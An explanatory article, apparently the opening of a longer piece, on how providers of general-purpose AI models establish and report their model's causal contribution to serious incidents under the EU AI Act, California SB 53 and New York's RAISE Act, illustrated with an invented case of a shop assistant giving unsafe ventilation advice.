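# Establishing a general-purpose AI model's causal contribution to harm in products built on it

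## What a composite AI product is, and who must say what caused a harm

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and companies build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Most people use such a model through a composite AI product, which combines one or more models with standing instructions, fetched documents, tools and other software, often from several companies. When a composite product plays a part in a death or serious injury, somebody has to work out what the model contributed. In the European Union, that job falls on the companies that make the most capable models, because the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

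In an invented case, a customer asks the assistant on a garden-chemical retailer's website whether a greenhouse disinfectant needs ventilation. The assistant answers in one short sentence that it does not. The customer sprays with the door and vents shut, breathes the fumes and ends up in hospital. Several things had gone wrong. The assistant had fetched an outdated safety sheet, written for an older formula that needed no ventilation. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input, required short answers without caveats. The main model added no warning. A second company's model, meant to catch dangerous answers, did not stop this one.

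### The parts, and what each does to the answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The surrounding software uses those probabilities to pick a piece at random, and the process repeats until the answer is complete, so the same input can produce different answers. Training determines both the model's general knowledge, such as that disinfectant fumes can injure, and its tendencies, such as whether it adds warnings that users didn't ask for.

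Everything else in the product reaches the model as input. In a simple assistant the system prompt, the fetched documents and the customer's question arrive together as one run of text, so one can write the answer *y* as a draw from

p_θ(*y* | *s*, *d*, *u*)

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *d* for the documents and *u* for the user's question. The notation earns its place because different people control different symbols. The company that trained the model set θ, and the customer typed *u*. Other companies chose *s* and *d*. Nobody in the chain fixed *y* alone.

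The system prompt sets the assistant's role, tone and limits. Developers train models to give it a lot of weight, so an instruction to leave out caveats can suppress a warning that the same model would have given if asked the question without the prompt. But models differ in how far they follow such an instruction when somebody's safety is at stake, and that difference lies in θ. The model may therefore still have contributed to the harm even if the prompt told it to be brief.

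Retrieval is the step that fetches documents and places them in the model's input. In a common design, software cuts the retailer's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the customer's question, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest. A passage can match the question closely and still be out of date. An old safety sheet and its replacement share nearly all their words, so the search may return either one unless somebody has deleted the old sheet or set the search to prefer the newest. If it returns the old sheet, the main model receives an official-looking passage with little to show that it is obsolete, except perhaps a date in the header.

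A tool is a program that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. A shop's AI assistant might use a tool to look up stock or place an order. A wrong result from a tool leads to errors in the model's output much as a wrong document does. If the tool can take actions, such as placing an order, an error in the model's output can also cause a harmful action.

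The agent framework, which engineers also call scaffolding, is the software that lets a model act in steps, call tools and pass work to other models. It controls what text goes into each step and when the process stops. For example, if the framework shortens a long safety sheet to save space and drops the line on ventilation, the model never receives that line. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists scaffolding among the reasons a model that is not state of the art may still pose society-wide risks.

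Some products add a checking model, which receives a question or a draft answer and returns a verdict, usually pass or block. The errors it can catch depend on its training and on what the builder gives it. In the garden case, a checker that receives only the one-sentence answer has very little evidence that the answer is wrong, because many products need no ventilation. It would be much more likely to catch the error if it also received the current safety sheet.

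The customer also affects the outcome, by wording the question and by deciding whether to act on the answer. A question that mentioned a closed greenhouse and a headache might well have drawn a different answer. In some products an employee also reviews answers before customers see them, but nobody does in this one.

Safeguards, too, are spread over these parts. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act last July, lists measures that could prevent AI systems from generating intimate images of people without their consent. Data cleaning and refusal training shape the model itself, while prompt design, runtime guardrails and content filters mostly sit around it. The recital concerns a different harm, but the garden assistant's safeguards are spread in the same way. A warning about fumes could have come from the main model's training, a better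 system prompt or a stricter checker, each of which belongs to a different company or team.

### The companies and the authorities

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's definitions of the parties. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider provides an AI system that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for private purposes.

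Suppose that a software firm built the garden assistant, wrote its system prompt and sells it to shops, while the retailer supplies the safety sheets. The firm is then the downstream provider and the retailer is the deployer. The company whose main model the firm pays to use is the model provider, and the company behind the checking model is another. (Had the retailer commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own brand, it could be the system's provider as well as its deployer.)

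The software firm is unlikely to count as the provider of the main model, even though it adapted the model heavily. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a system prompt and connecting a folder of safety sheets uses no training compute. The original provider also keeps its duties when another firm builds the model into a product. The guidelines quote recital 97 of the Act, under which the rules for models also apply once a model forms part of a system.

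Supervision is split the same way. Each member state has a market surveillance authority that supervises AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office can request information, evaluate a model, require corrective measures up to recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

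The July 2026 amendments give the AI Office exclusive charge of a system when one company or corporate group makes both the system and its model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The garden assistant and its main model have different makers, so a national authority would examine the assistant and the AI Office would examine the model. The two can share some of what they learn. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a national authority may ask the AI Office to request a model's technical documentation on its behalf.

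### The duty to report

A model provider must report incidents only if its model is among the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, here called systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes this threshold as under review. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 such providers. In the garden case, we assume that the main model is in the class. Whether the second company must also report depends on whether its checking model is in the class too.

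The duty is a single clause, Article 55(1)(c). As reprinted in Prighter's *Article 55*, it obliges providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report this without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail to this. It is voluntary, but following it is the most straightforward way for a provider to show that it complies. A provider that follows it reports the chain of events that led to the incident, the material that shows the model's involvement and, eventually, a root cause analysis. That analysis has to describe the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguard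 that failed. In the garden case, these are the one-sentence answer, the safety sheet, the system prompt and the checker's verdict. Under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which ought to make providers less reluctant to file one. First reports are due within days, long before a root cause analysis could be ready.

The main model's provider starts with little of this material. It may have logs of the text that went into and came out of its model, but it probably has nothing on why the retailer's folder still contained an old sheet. Samwald and colleagues have providers document how their models fit into AI systems, but only as far as the providers know. They also warn that information about an incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider hears of it.

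Makers of AI systems have a parallel duty to report, but it would probably not help here. Article 73 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, along with safety components of regulated products. A shop assistant does not obviously fit either description, and a recital in the 2026 amending regulation states that a system meant solely for user assistance performs no safety function. The AI Act may therefore require a report on the greenhouse accident only from the model provider, the company furthest removed from it.

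### An incident of a system, a duty on the maker of a model

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system counts as a serious incident if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

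The customer's stay in hospital very likely meets the first. But the definition is about AI systems, while Article 55 is addressed to the providers of models and doesn't tie the incident to the provider's own model. Taken literally, Article 55 would require every provider in the class to report on every accident with any AI system. Nobody can have intended that, so the link has to come from somewhere else.

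Recital 115 supplies one. Recitals explain an act's purpose and help courts interpret its articles, but they cannot create a duty alone. In the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Combined with the definition in Article 3(49), that sentence contains two causal steps: the use of the model must cause an incident of the system, and the incident must directly or indirectly lead to harm. In the garden case, the second step is easy to establish because the assistant gave wrong advice and the customer followed it. The first is harder because an old document, a bad instruction and a lax checker were also involved. The words "directly or indirectly" apply only to the second step, so a provider could argue that "causes" alone requires a closer connection. The counterargument is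 that the recital covers the model's *use* as well as its development, and most use of these models happens inside products that other companies build.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission instead wrote that, for the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the AI Office treats "any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose AI model" as a serious incident if one of the listed harms results from it, directly or indirectly. This wording replaces "system" with "model" in the definition and combines the two steps into one. The Commission also added serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

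An indirect contribution is now clearly enough, which favours reporting harms from composite products, but something must also have happened that counts as an incident or malfunction *of the model*. The garden provider could argue that nothing did, because its model repeated the document it was given, as briefly as it was told to. An investigator could answer that a model which passes on advice about spraying chemicals in a closed space without a warning has malfunctioned, whatever its instructions were. The investigator could also point out that the Act lists "incident" as an alternative to "malfunctioning" and never defines it. This second answer seems stronger because it does not depend on agreement about how a good model would have behaved.

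Samwald and colleagues use another wording in the code, where the deadlines for a first report apply if the *involvement* of the provider's model "(directly or indirectly) led to" a listed harm. There is no need to show that the model malfunctioned. However, the code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's own definition wherever Article 3 defines a term, and Article 3 still refers to an "AI system". Lawmakers amended Article 3 in 2026 to revise the definition of a safety component and add two categories of company, but the definition of a serious incident is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. One should not read much into that, because the amendments were meant to simplify the Act and left much of it as it was.

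For now, the Commission's reading is the one that matters in practice. Its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that does not report the greenhouse case because no "AI system" of its own was involved would be taking a considerable risk. The meaning of "leads to" is harder to settle. Without the old safety sheet, the customer might never have received the bad advice, and the same may be true of the system prompt, the main model and the checker. None of these texts sets out how to decide whether one contributor among several led to a harm, and the causal tests that lawyers use elsewhere can produce different results for the same model.

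## Choosing the causal test

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* contains the closest thing the EU has to an official causal test for AI incidents. The Commission wrote it for a different purpose, to explain when makers of high-risk AI systems must report an incident. It uses a but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. This usually gives a sensible answer for a whole product. But when the model is one of several faulty parts, the test can imply that none of them caused the harm, so it is worth comparing with tests from tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful harm), computer science and American statutes.

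### The Commission's draft

Under paragraph 13 of the draft, an incident or malfunction caused a harm if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". "In its concrete form" means as the harm actually happened, so a provider could not deny causation by arguing that a careless gardener would eventually have inhaled something harmful.

The provider does not have to be certain. Paragraph 13 also covers incidents that are "likely to be causal", but explains this in a garbled parenthesis that mentions both "reasonably likely" and "more probable". Those are different standards. If there is a 30% chance that the assistant's answer made the difference, one could call the link reasonably likely, but not more probable than not. Article 73 itself favours the lower standard. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a report is due once the provider has established a causal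 link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, suspicion is enough. (The EU code for general-purpose models has a similar phrase, "suspect with reasonable likelihood".)

Indirect causes also count under paragraph 13, which calls them secondary effects. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Similar examples cover loans and job applications. In all of them, the system still counts as a cause of the harm even though a person or an organisation acted on its output.

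The greenhouse accident fits this pattern. If the assistant had told the customer to ventilate, the customer would probably have opened the door. Like the physician's decision, the customer's decision to spray with everything shut does not break the causal chain.

However, that settles only whether the assistant caused the harm. To use the test on a model, one has to put the model's behaviour in the system's place and ask the question again. In the case as first described, all four faulty parts would probably pass:

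- With the current safety sheet, the model would have answered that the product needs ventilation.
- Without the ban on caveats, it might well have added a warning about fumes.
- A model that warned about fumes in spite of the ban would have prevented the accident.
- So would a checker that blocked the answer.

The test does not rank these causes, and finding one does not rule out another. The main model's provider therefore cannot show that its model was not a cause just by pointing to the old sheet. However, whether the model counts as a cause depends on what we imagine replacing it with, because a different model might also have followed the prompt.

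Under paragraph 14, causation should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to users' unexpected errors. This is a limit on responsibility more than a test of cause. If the customer had mixed the disinfectant with bleach on a whim, the wrong advice about ventilation might still be a but-for cause of the poisoning, but paragraph 14 would probably exclude the case.

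The limit changes little in the actual case. The shop's assistant is meant to answer questions about products, and believing its answer is hardly an unexpected error. The retailer's part is less clear, because the draft does not define "system-users" and the retailer, as the deployer, also uses the system in the Act's sense. The retailer made an error by leaving an outdated sheet in its folder, but old documents are so common in company folders that a provider could hardly call this unexpected. The words "intended purpose" restrict even less for a general-purpose model, since its provider intends it for an enormous range of uses.

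### A draft test for a duty that binds almost nobody yet

Paragraph 4 of the draft excludes the incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report under Article 55. For those, the draft refers readers to the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines, neither of which sets out a causal test. The draft also does not seem to have become final. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September and the Commission took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). That page still offers only the draft.

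Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds very few companies, if any, until December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the timetable as amended in 2026, including the list of provisions that start later than the general date of 2 August 2026. That list omits Article 73 but includes most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Those parts of Article 6 start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The European Union's amending regulation also exempts most systems already on the market by then, unless their makers significantly change the design.

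Article 55, by contrast, has applied since August 2025. The draft is still the obvious place for the AI Office to start, because both duties use the same definition of a serious incident. A provider that wanted to avoid reporting could also cite the draft.

### When two faults would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have burned it, then under the but-for test neither fire caused the damage. The court instead accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

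A small change to the garden case produces the same problem. Suppose the main model had learned the old formula's safety advice from web pages during training, and would have told the customer that the product needs no ventilation even without the retailer's sheet. Suppose also that a model without this learned mistake would have repeated the old sheet. If only one of the two faults had been removed, the customer would still have received the wrong answer. Under a strict but-for test, the model's provider and the retailer can therefore each blame the other and correctly say that their own fault made no difference.

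The test still works for the assistant as a whole, because the accident would not have happened without the wrong answer. The Commission wrote the test for whole systems, so it did not need to consider which part of a system was at fault. The gap appears only when someone applies the test to a model inside the product.

The but-for test works well for failed safeguards. A dangerous answer reaches the customer only if every safeguard lets it through, so each one that failed is a but-for cause. The test works poorly when several sources could each produce the same mistake, because removing any one of them would not prevent it. Perversely, the worse the retailer's folder is, the less the model appears to have contributed to the harm.

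Missing safeguards can also hide each other's contribution to harm. Suppose the software firm's program cuts every answer down to its first sentence. The model wrote no warning, and the program would have cut one off anyway. Adding a warning or removing the cut would have changed nothing unless both were done, so the provider could truthfully say that a better model would not have helped. This may be fairly common in products designed to give short answers.

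Paragraph 13's reference to the harm "in its concrete form" does not help either. A more exact description of the harm can make the but-for test work when the second cause would have produced a slightly different harm, such as a later or milder one. Here, the second cause would have led the customer to read much the same sentence and breathe the same fumes.

### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright set out the best-known repair in his 1985 article *Causation in Tort Law*, developing an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A set is sufficient if its conditions were all actually present and were together enough to produce the harm. The factor is necessary if the set would not have been enough without it.

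The following set of conditions is enough to produce the accident: the old sheet, a model that relies on the documents it receives, a checker that passes the answer, and a customer who follows the advice in a closed greenhouse. The set does not include the model's learned mistake. Without the sheet, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the sheet is a cause. A second set, with the learned mistake in place of the sheet, shows in the same way that the mistake is also a cause. By the same test, each of the two fires is a cause.

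The NESS test counts a factor as a cause if it was necessary within a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, whereas the but-for test requires it to have been necessary given everything else that happened. Under NESS, the set may therefore leave out a backup that would have produced the harm anyway, even though the backup existed.

The case of the shortened answer is harder. Wright discussed a similar case in which a driver never braked, but the car's brakes would not have worked anyway. He concluded that the driver's failure to brake was the cause, because the defective brakes were never used. By the same reasoning, the model's missing warning caused the accident, and the program's shortening of the answer did not, because there was no warning to remove. Other scholars have disputed Wright's conclusion about the car. Their disagreement is understandable, since his reasoning seems to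 let a firm that cuts off every warning escape responsibility merely because the model failed first.

Sufficiency is also hard to apply to language models, because a set of conditions is sufficient only if the harm always follows from it, and the same input can produce different answers. If the main model gives the wrong answer in seven runs out of ten, then no combination of sheet, prompt and weights was strictly sufficient. An investigator can restore sufficiency by adding that run's random choices to the set, but learns little from doing so. Accepting a set that makes the wrong answer very likely is more practical, but someone must then decide how likely it has to be.

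### Actual causation, and a measure of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result by a more mathematical route in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a case with variables and equations, then define what it means for one event to be an actual cause of another, that is, a cause in this particular case and not just in general. For the garden case with the learned mistake, four variables will do. Let *F* be 1 if the software fetched the old sheet and 0 if it fetched nothing. Let *T* be 1 if the model had learned the old advice in training, *C* be 1 if the checker passed the answer, and *H* be 1 if the customer came to harm. Then

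*H* = (*F* or *T*) and *C*

and in the accident all four variables were 1. Leaving out some technical detail, *F* = 1 is an actual cause of the harm if three conditions hold:

1. Both *F* = 1 and the harm really happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables, possibly to values they did not have, such that the harm occurs with *F* = 1 and disappears with *F* = 0. With *F* = 1, the harm must also survive if one makes only some of those changes, or holds any remaining variable at its actual value.
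3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (This matters only when the proposed cause is a combination of events.)

The test for the sheet sets *T* to 0, as if the model had never learned the old advice. The harm then occurs with the sheet and not without it, so the sheet is an actual cause. The learned mistake passes when *F* is set to 0, and the checker passes without any changes. Without the extra demand in condition 2, one could make almost anything look like a cause by imagining a strange enough world around it.

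Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern–Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. In that version, neither the sheet nor the learned mistake is a cause alone, but each is part of the cause they form together. Being part of a cause should be enough for a provider deciding whether to report.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility is

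1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the factor makes a difference. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

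The garden case comes out as follows.

| Factor | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Halpern–Pearl cause (2005)? | Changes needed (*k*) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old safety sheet | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Model's learned mistake | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Checker passing the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The numbers measure how close each factor came to being a but-for cause. They are not shares of the blame, since they add up to 2, and they are a poor guide to who behaved worst. The checker scores twice as much as either source of the wrong advice, even if it received only one harmless-looking sentence. If the retailer's folder had also held an old product page that was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer, the learned mistake would drop to 1/3, although the model would be the same. If a regulator used a minimum score to decide which incidents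 count, providers would therefore benefit when their customers were careless.

The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. In the shortened-answer case, suppose the variables are whether the model wrote a warning and whether the program keeps everything after the first sentence. Both faults then count as causes, with a responsibility of 1/2 each. Suppose the investigator adds a variable for whether the program *actually cut off* a warning, which it did not, since the model wrote none. Under condition 2 the investigator may hold that variable at its actual value, and the program is then no longer a cause. Only the model's missing warning remains a cause, which matches Wright's answer for the driver.

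Both descriptions of the case are accurate, but the second is more detailed. The choice between them could decide whether the software firm's program counts as a cause. The product's logs would show whether the program cut anything, but no log records whether the model copied the sheet or drew on its training, because both happen in the same calculation.

### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

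California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the phrase "materially contribute" as its causal test instead of a formula like the academics'. The bill applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report, among other things, harm from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model, or its use or deployment, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

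One customer hospitalized after bad advice falls far short of this definition. Even a thousand such customers would probably not meet it, because the assistant did none of the three things. The definition's causal wording is still worth borrowing because it addresses composite products. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", unless the model itself materially contributed to the harm.

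Under this clause, harm from a combination of model and software stays within the definition as long as the model contributed materially, so the involvement of other software does not by itself exempt the developer. This may add nothing, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. But the clause does imply that a model can be one cause of a harm without contributing materially to it, so a but-for cause might be too small to count. The clause also refers only to software, which covers the search program and the checker, but perhaps not an outdated safety sheet.

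SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". Courts have used similar words for decades, mostly in cases where the harm had more than one cause. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a British worker fell ill from breathing silica dust, some of which his employer had wrongly failed to remove. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have removed had contributed materially to the disease, and it counted any more than negligible contribution as material. In civil cases, California's courts ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court said in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that this test generally gives the same result as the but-for test, except where each of several independent causes would have been enough to cause the harm by itself.

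If courts read SB 53 the same way, the learned mistake and the old sheet would both pass its test, much as they pass NESS. The main model also wrote the sentence the customer relied on, which looks like more than a negligible part. A developer could reply that its model only repeated a document that other software had given it. The statute provides no way to measure when a part becomes material, so two careful investigators could disagree.

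Another exclusion in SB 53 works like a but-for test with a fixed comparison. It covers information from a model that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, presumably because the person could have found it anyway. This would be quite generous to the provider in the garden case. The old safety advice may still be on the manufacturer's website, but the customer asked the assistant and had no reason to look for a superseded sheet.

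New York first tried something more elaborate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered large-scale harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. "Enabled" seems broader than "caused", because it can include help that merely put a harm within somebody's reach. The bill then took much of that breadth back with a rule on intervening human conduct. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if:

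- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Suppose a gardening firm's employee had asked the assistant and then sprayed a client's greenhouse with the client inside. Leaving aside the bill's threshold of 100 victims, the case could well have met its causal test. People tend to follow a shop's safety advice, and a model that warned about fumes would have been a safer design. A terrorist who used a model's help to build a weapon would be harder to bring under that test, because someone can foresee that such a person might exist without thinking an attack is probable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York's "probable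 consequence" wording as the narrower of the two standards.

That comparison is now out of date. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts "materially contribute", repeats California's clause on other software, and drops both "materially enabled" and the rule on intervening humans. It still lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. But under a test of material contribution, a developer has to show that its own model's part was immaterial, even if somebody else was also responsible.

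*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo as allowing a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The January 2026 bill does not repeat this allowance, which would have affected what a report must contain but not which incidents count.

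### How many reports each test would bring

NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition catch the most incidents. Every but-for cause passes them too, and they add the cases in which one fault hides behind another. A test of material contribution keeps many of those added cases but drops the ones where the model's part was slight. But-for drops all of them, and the Commission's paragraph 14 then removes some unusual uses as well. For harms that another person inflicts, the original RAISE rule is the narrowest of all. (A rule that applied whenever a model was in use at the time would catch more than any of these, because it would not require a cause.)

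If the factor tested is simply "the model", it counts as a cause under both NESS and but-for in almost every case where somebody relied on its output. A model that faithfully translated a dangerous instruction would count, and so would the electricity supply. Reports based on such a broad test would be accurate, but the AI Office would learn nothing from them that it could use to make a model safer. Testing a specific behaviour, such as the learned mistake or the missing warning, avoids this problem. A provider would then report the greenhouse case because its model had learned outdated safety advice, but would not report a harm merely because the product used its model.

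The standard of proof produces a different kind of false report, in which the provider suspected its model but was wrong. If a provider reports every case in which the probability that its model was a cause is at least *t*, and its probabilities are accurate, then on average at most a share 1 − *t* of its reports will be false. Under "more probable than not", that is at most about half. If "reasonable likelihood" means 20%, up to four in five reports could be false, although the real share would be lower because many cases would be well above the threshold. Neither Article 73 nor the draft gives a figure, and the choice of threshold could easily affect the number of reports more than the choice between but-for and NESS.

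Reporting too many incidents does have drawbacks. In a passage on fundamental rights in its draft, the European Commission warns that without a filter for seriousness, authorities could receive a stream of incidents that need no action from them. Providers would also have to investigate each case. But a mistaken report should harm a provider less than a mistaken admission of liability would. The Commission takes the same position on this as the code, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

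NESS seems the better test for deciding whether to report, even though but-for is easier to apply. This is mainly because a general-purpose model is in many products at once, while the retailer's folder is in only one. In the greenhouse accident, the model's learned mistake failed the but-for test because of the old sheet. In another shop's assistant, without such a sheet, the same mistake could be the only thing wrong, and an authority that relied on but-for would not hear about it until it caused harm there. The draft describes reporting under Article 73 as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and the same purpose makes sense for models.

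A provider can still begin with the but-for test, because a behaviour that passes it also passes the NESS test. If the behaviour fails the but-for test, the provider should check whether another fault would have produced the same harm before concluding that its model made no contribution. To do this, the provider needs to know about the retailer's folder, the prompt and the checker, and it will not have most of that information when the first report is due.

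## Filing the first report before the cause is known

A provider that follows the EU's code of practice has between two and fifteen days to send its first report on a serious incident. For the greenhouse accident it would have fifteen. The provider does not have to know the cause by then. Under Commitment 9, which contains the reporting procedure, it first reports what happened and explains the cause later. It may leave gaps as long as it marks them.

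### The deadlines

In Measure 9.3 of the code, Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines, which depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

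The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". The days are presumably calendar days, since the code specifies "business days" elsewhere. It also allows for delay in "exceptional circumstances", but gives no examples.

The harm can get worse before the reporting deadline. If the customer died on the twelfth day and the provider had not yet reported anything, the ten-day limit for a death would already have passed. The code has no rule for this, and the only sensible course would be to report at once.

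After the first report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider therefore has a good deal of control over when the 60 days begin, and so over when the root cause analysis is due. If it kept an incident open for a year, it would have to send about thirteen updates but no final report in that time. However, each update must add any missing information that has become available, so a provider that found the cause in the second month could not properly withhold it.

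The AI Act itself sets no reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models. A provider that has not signed the code therefore only has to report "without undue delay", although the AI Office would probably use the code's deadlines to judge what counts as undue.

### When the clock starts

A provider must report if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a listed harm, or if the provider establishes such a causal link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The deadline, however, depends on when the provider becomes aware of the model's *involvement*, a term the drafters did not define.

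A provider can usually tell that its model was involved before it can tell whether the model caused harm. It might learn within a day that its model wrote a certain answer, but need three weeks to find any reason to think the answer did harm. In that case, Measure 9.3, read literally, would have required a report before the provider suspected that the answer had done harm.

The wording suggests that "involvement" does not have to mean a causal part in the harm. Samwald and colleagues wrote of the involvement *leading to* the harm, which would be an odd phrase if involvement already meant causing it. A provider in that position could still argue for the causal meaning, so that the time runs only from its first real suspicion. But the duty also applies where the model did in fact lead to the harm, whatever the provider suspected at the time. A provider that waits until it is sure therefore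 risks finding, through its own investigation, that the report was overdue.

Suppose that the customer falls ill in the greenhouse on 12 October, and that the provider's staff find out about it in stages.

| Date | What the staff learn | Report due if awareness began then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | A local newspaper writes that a shop's chatbot gave dangerous advice, but does not name the model | 31 October |
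| 19 October | The software firm emails the provider's support desk, names the model and quotes the answer | 3 November |
| 23 October | The support desk forwards the email to the incident team | 7 November |
| 27 October | The team finds the exchange in the provider's logs | 11 November |
| 2 November | The team compares the answer with the current safety sheet and suspects that it led to the harm | 17 November |

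The earliest and latest deadlines are seventeen days apart, which is longer than the fifteen-day limit itself.

The newspaper story seems too early a starting point, because nobody could tell from it whose model was involved. Under the code, though, providers are supposed to look through media reports, police reports and social media for incidents, so somebody should have followed the story up. The date in November is too late, because by then the team had known for six days that its model wrote the answer. That leaves the three dates in between. The choice among them depends on whether a company is aware of something as soon as one employee has the email or only once the right people have checked it.

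Data protection law has a similar problem, because a company must normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In its *Guidelines 9/2022*, the European Data Protection Board treats a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred, and it allows a short investigation first. By analogy, the provider could try to defend counting from 27 October. But it was not investigating during the four days the email sat at a support desk, so it would do better to count from 19 October and report by 3 November.

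The AI Office may find it hard to tell which date a provider used, because the code's list of required information does not include the date of awareness. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a separate form for makers of high-risk AI systems, has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the date on which the maker became aware that it was reportable. An official can use those dates to see how much time passed between each step. A model provider could voluntarily include them in its own report, and a provider that had acted promptly would have good reason to do so.

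### What is due at first and what can wait

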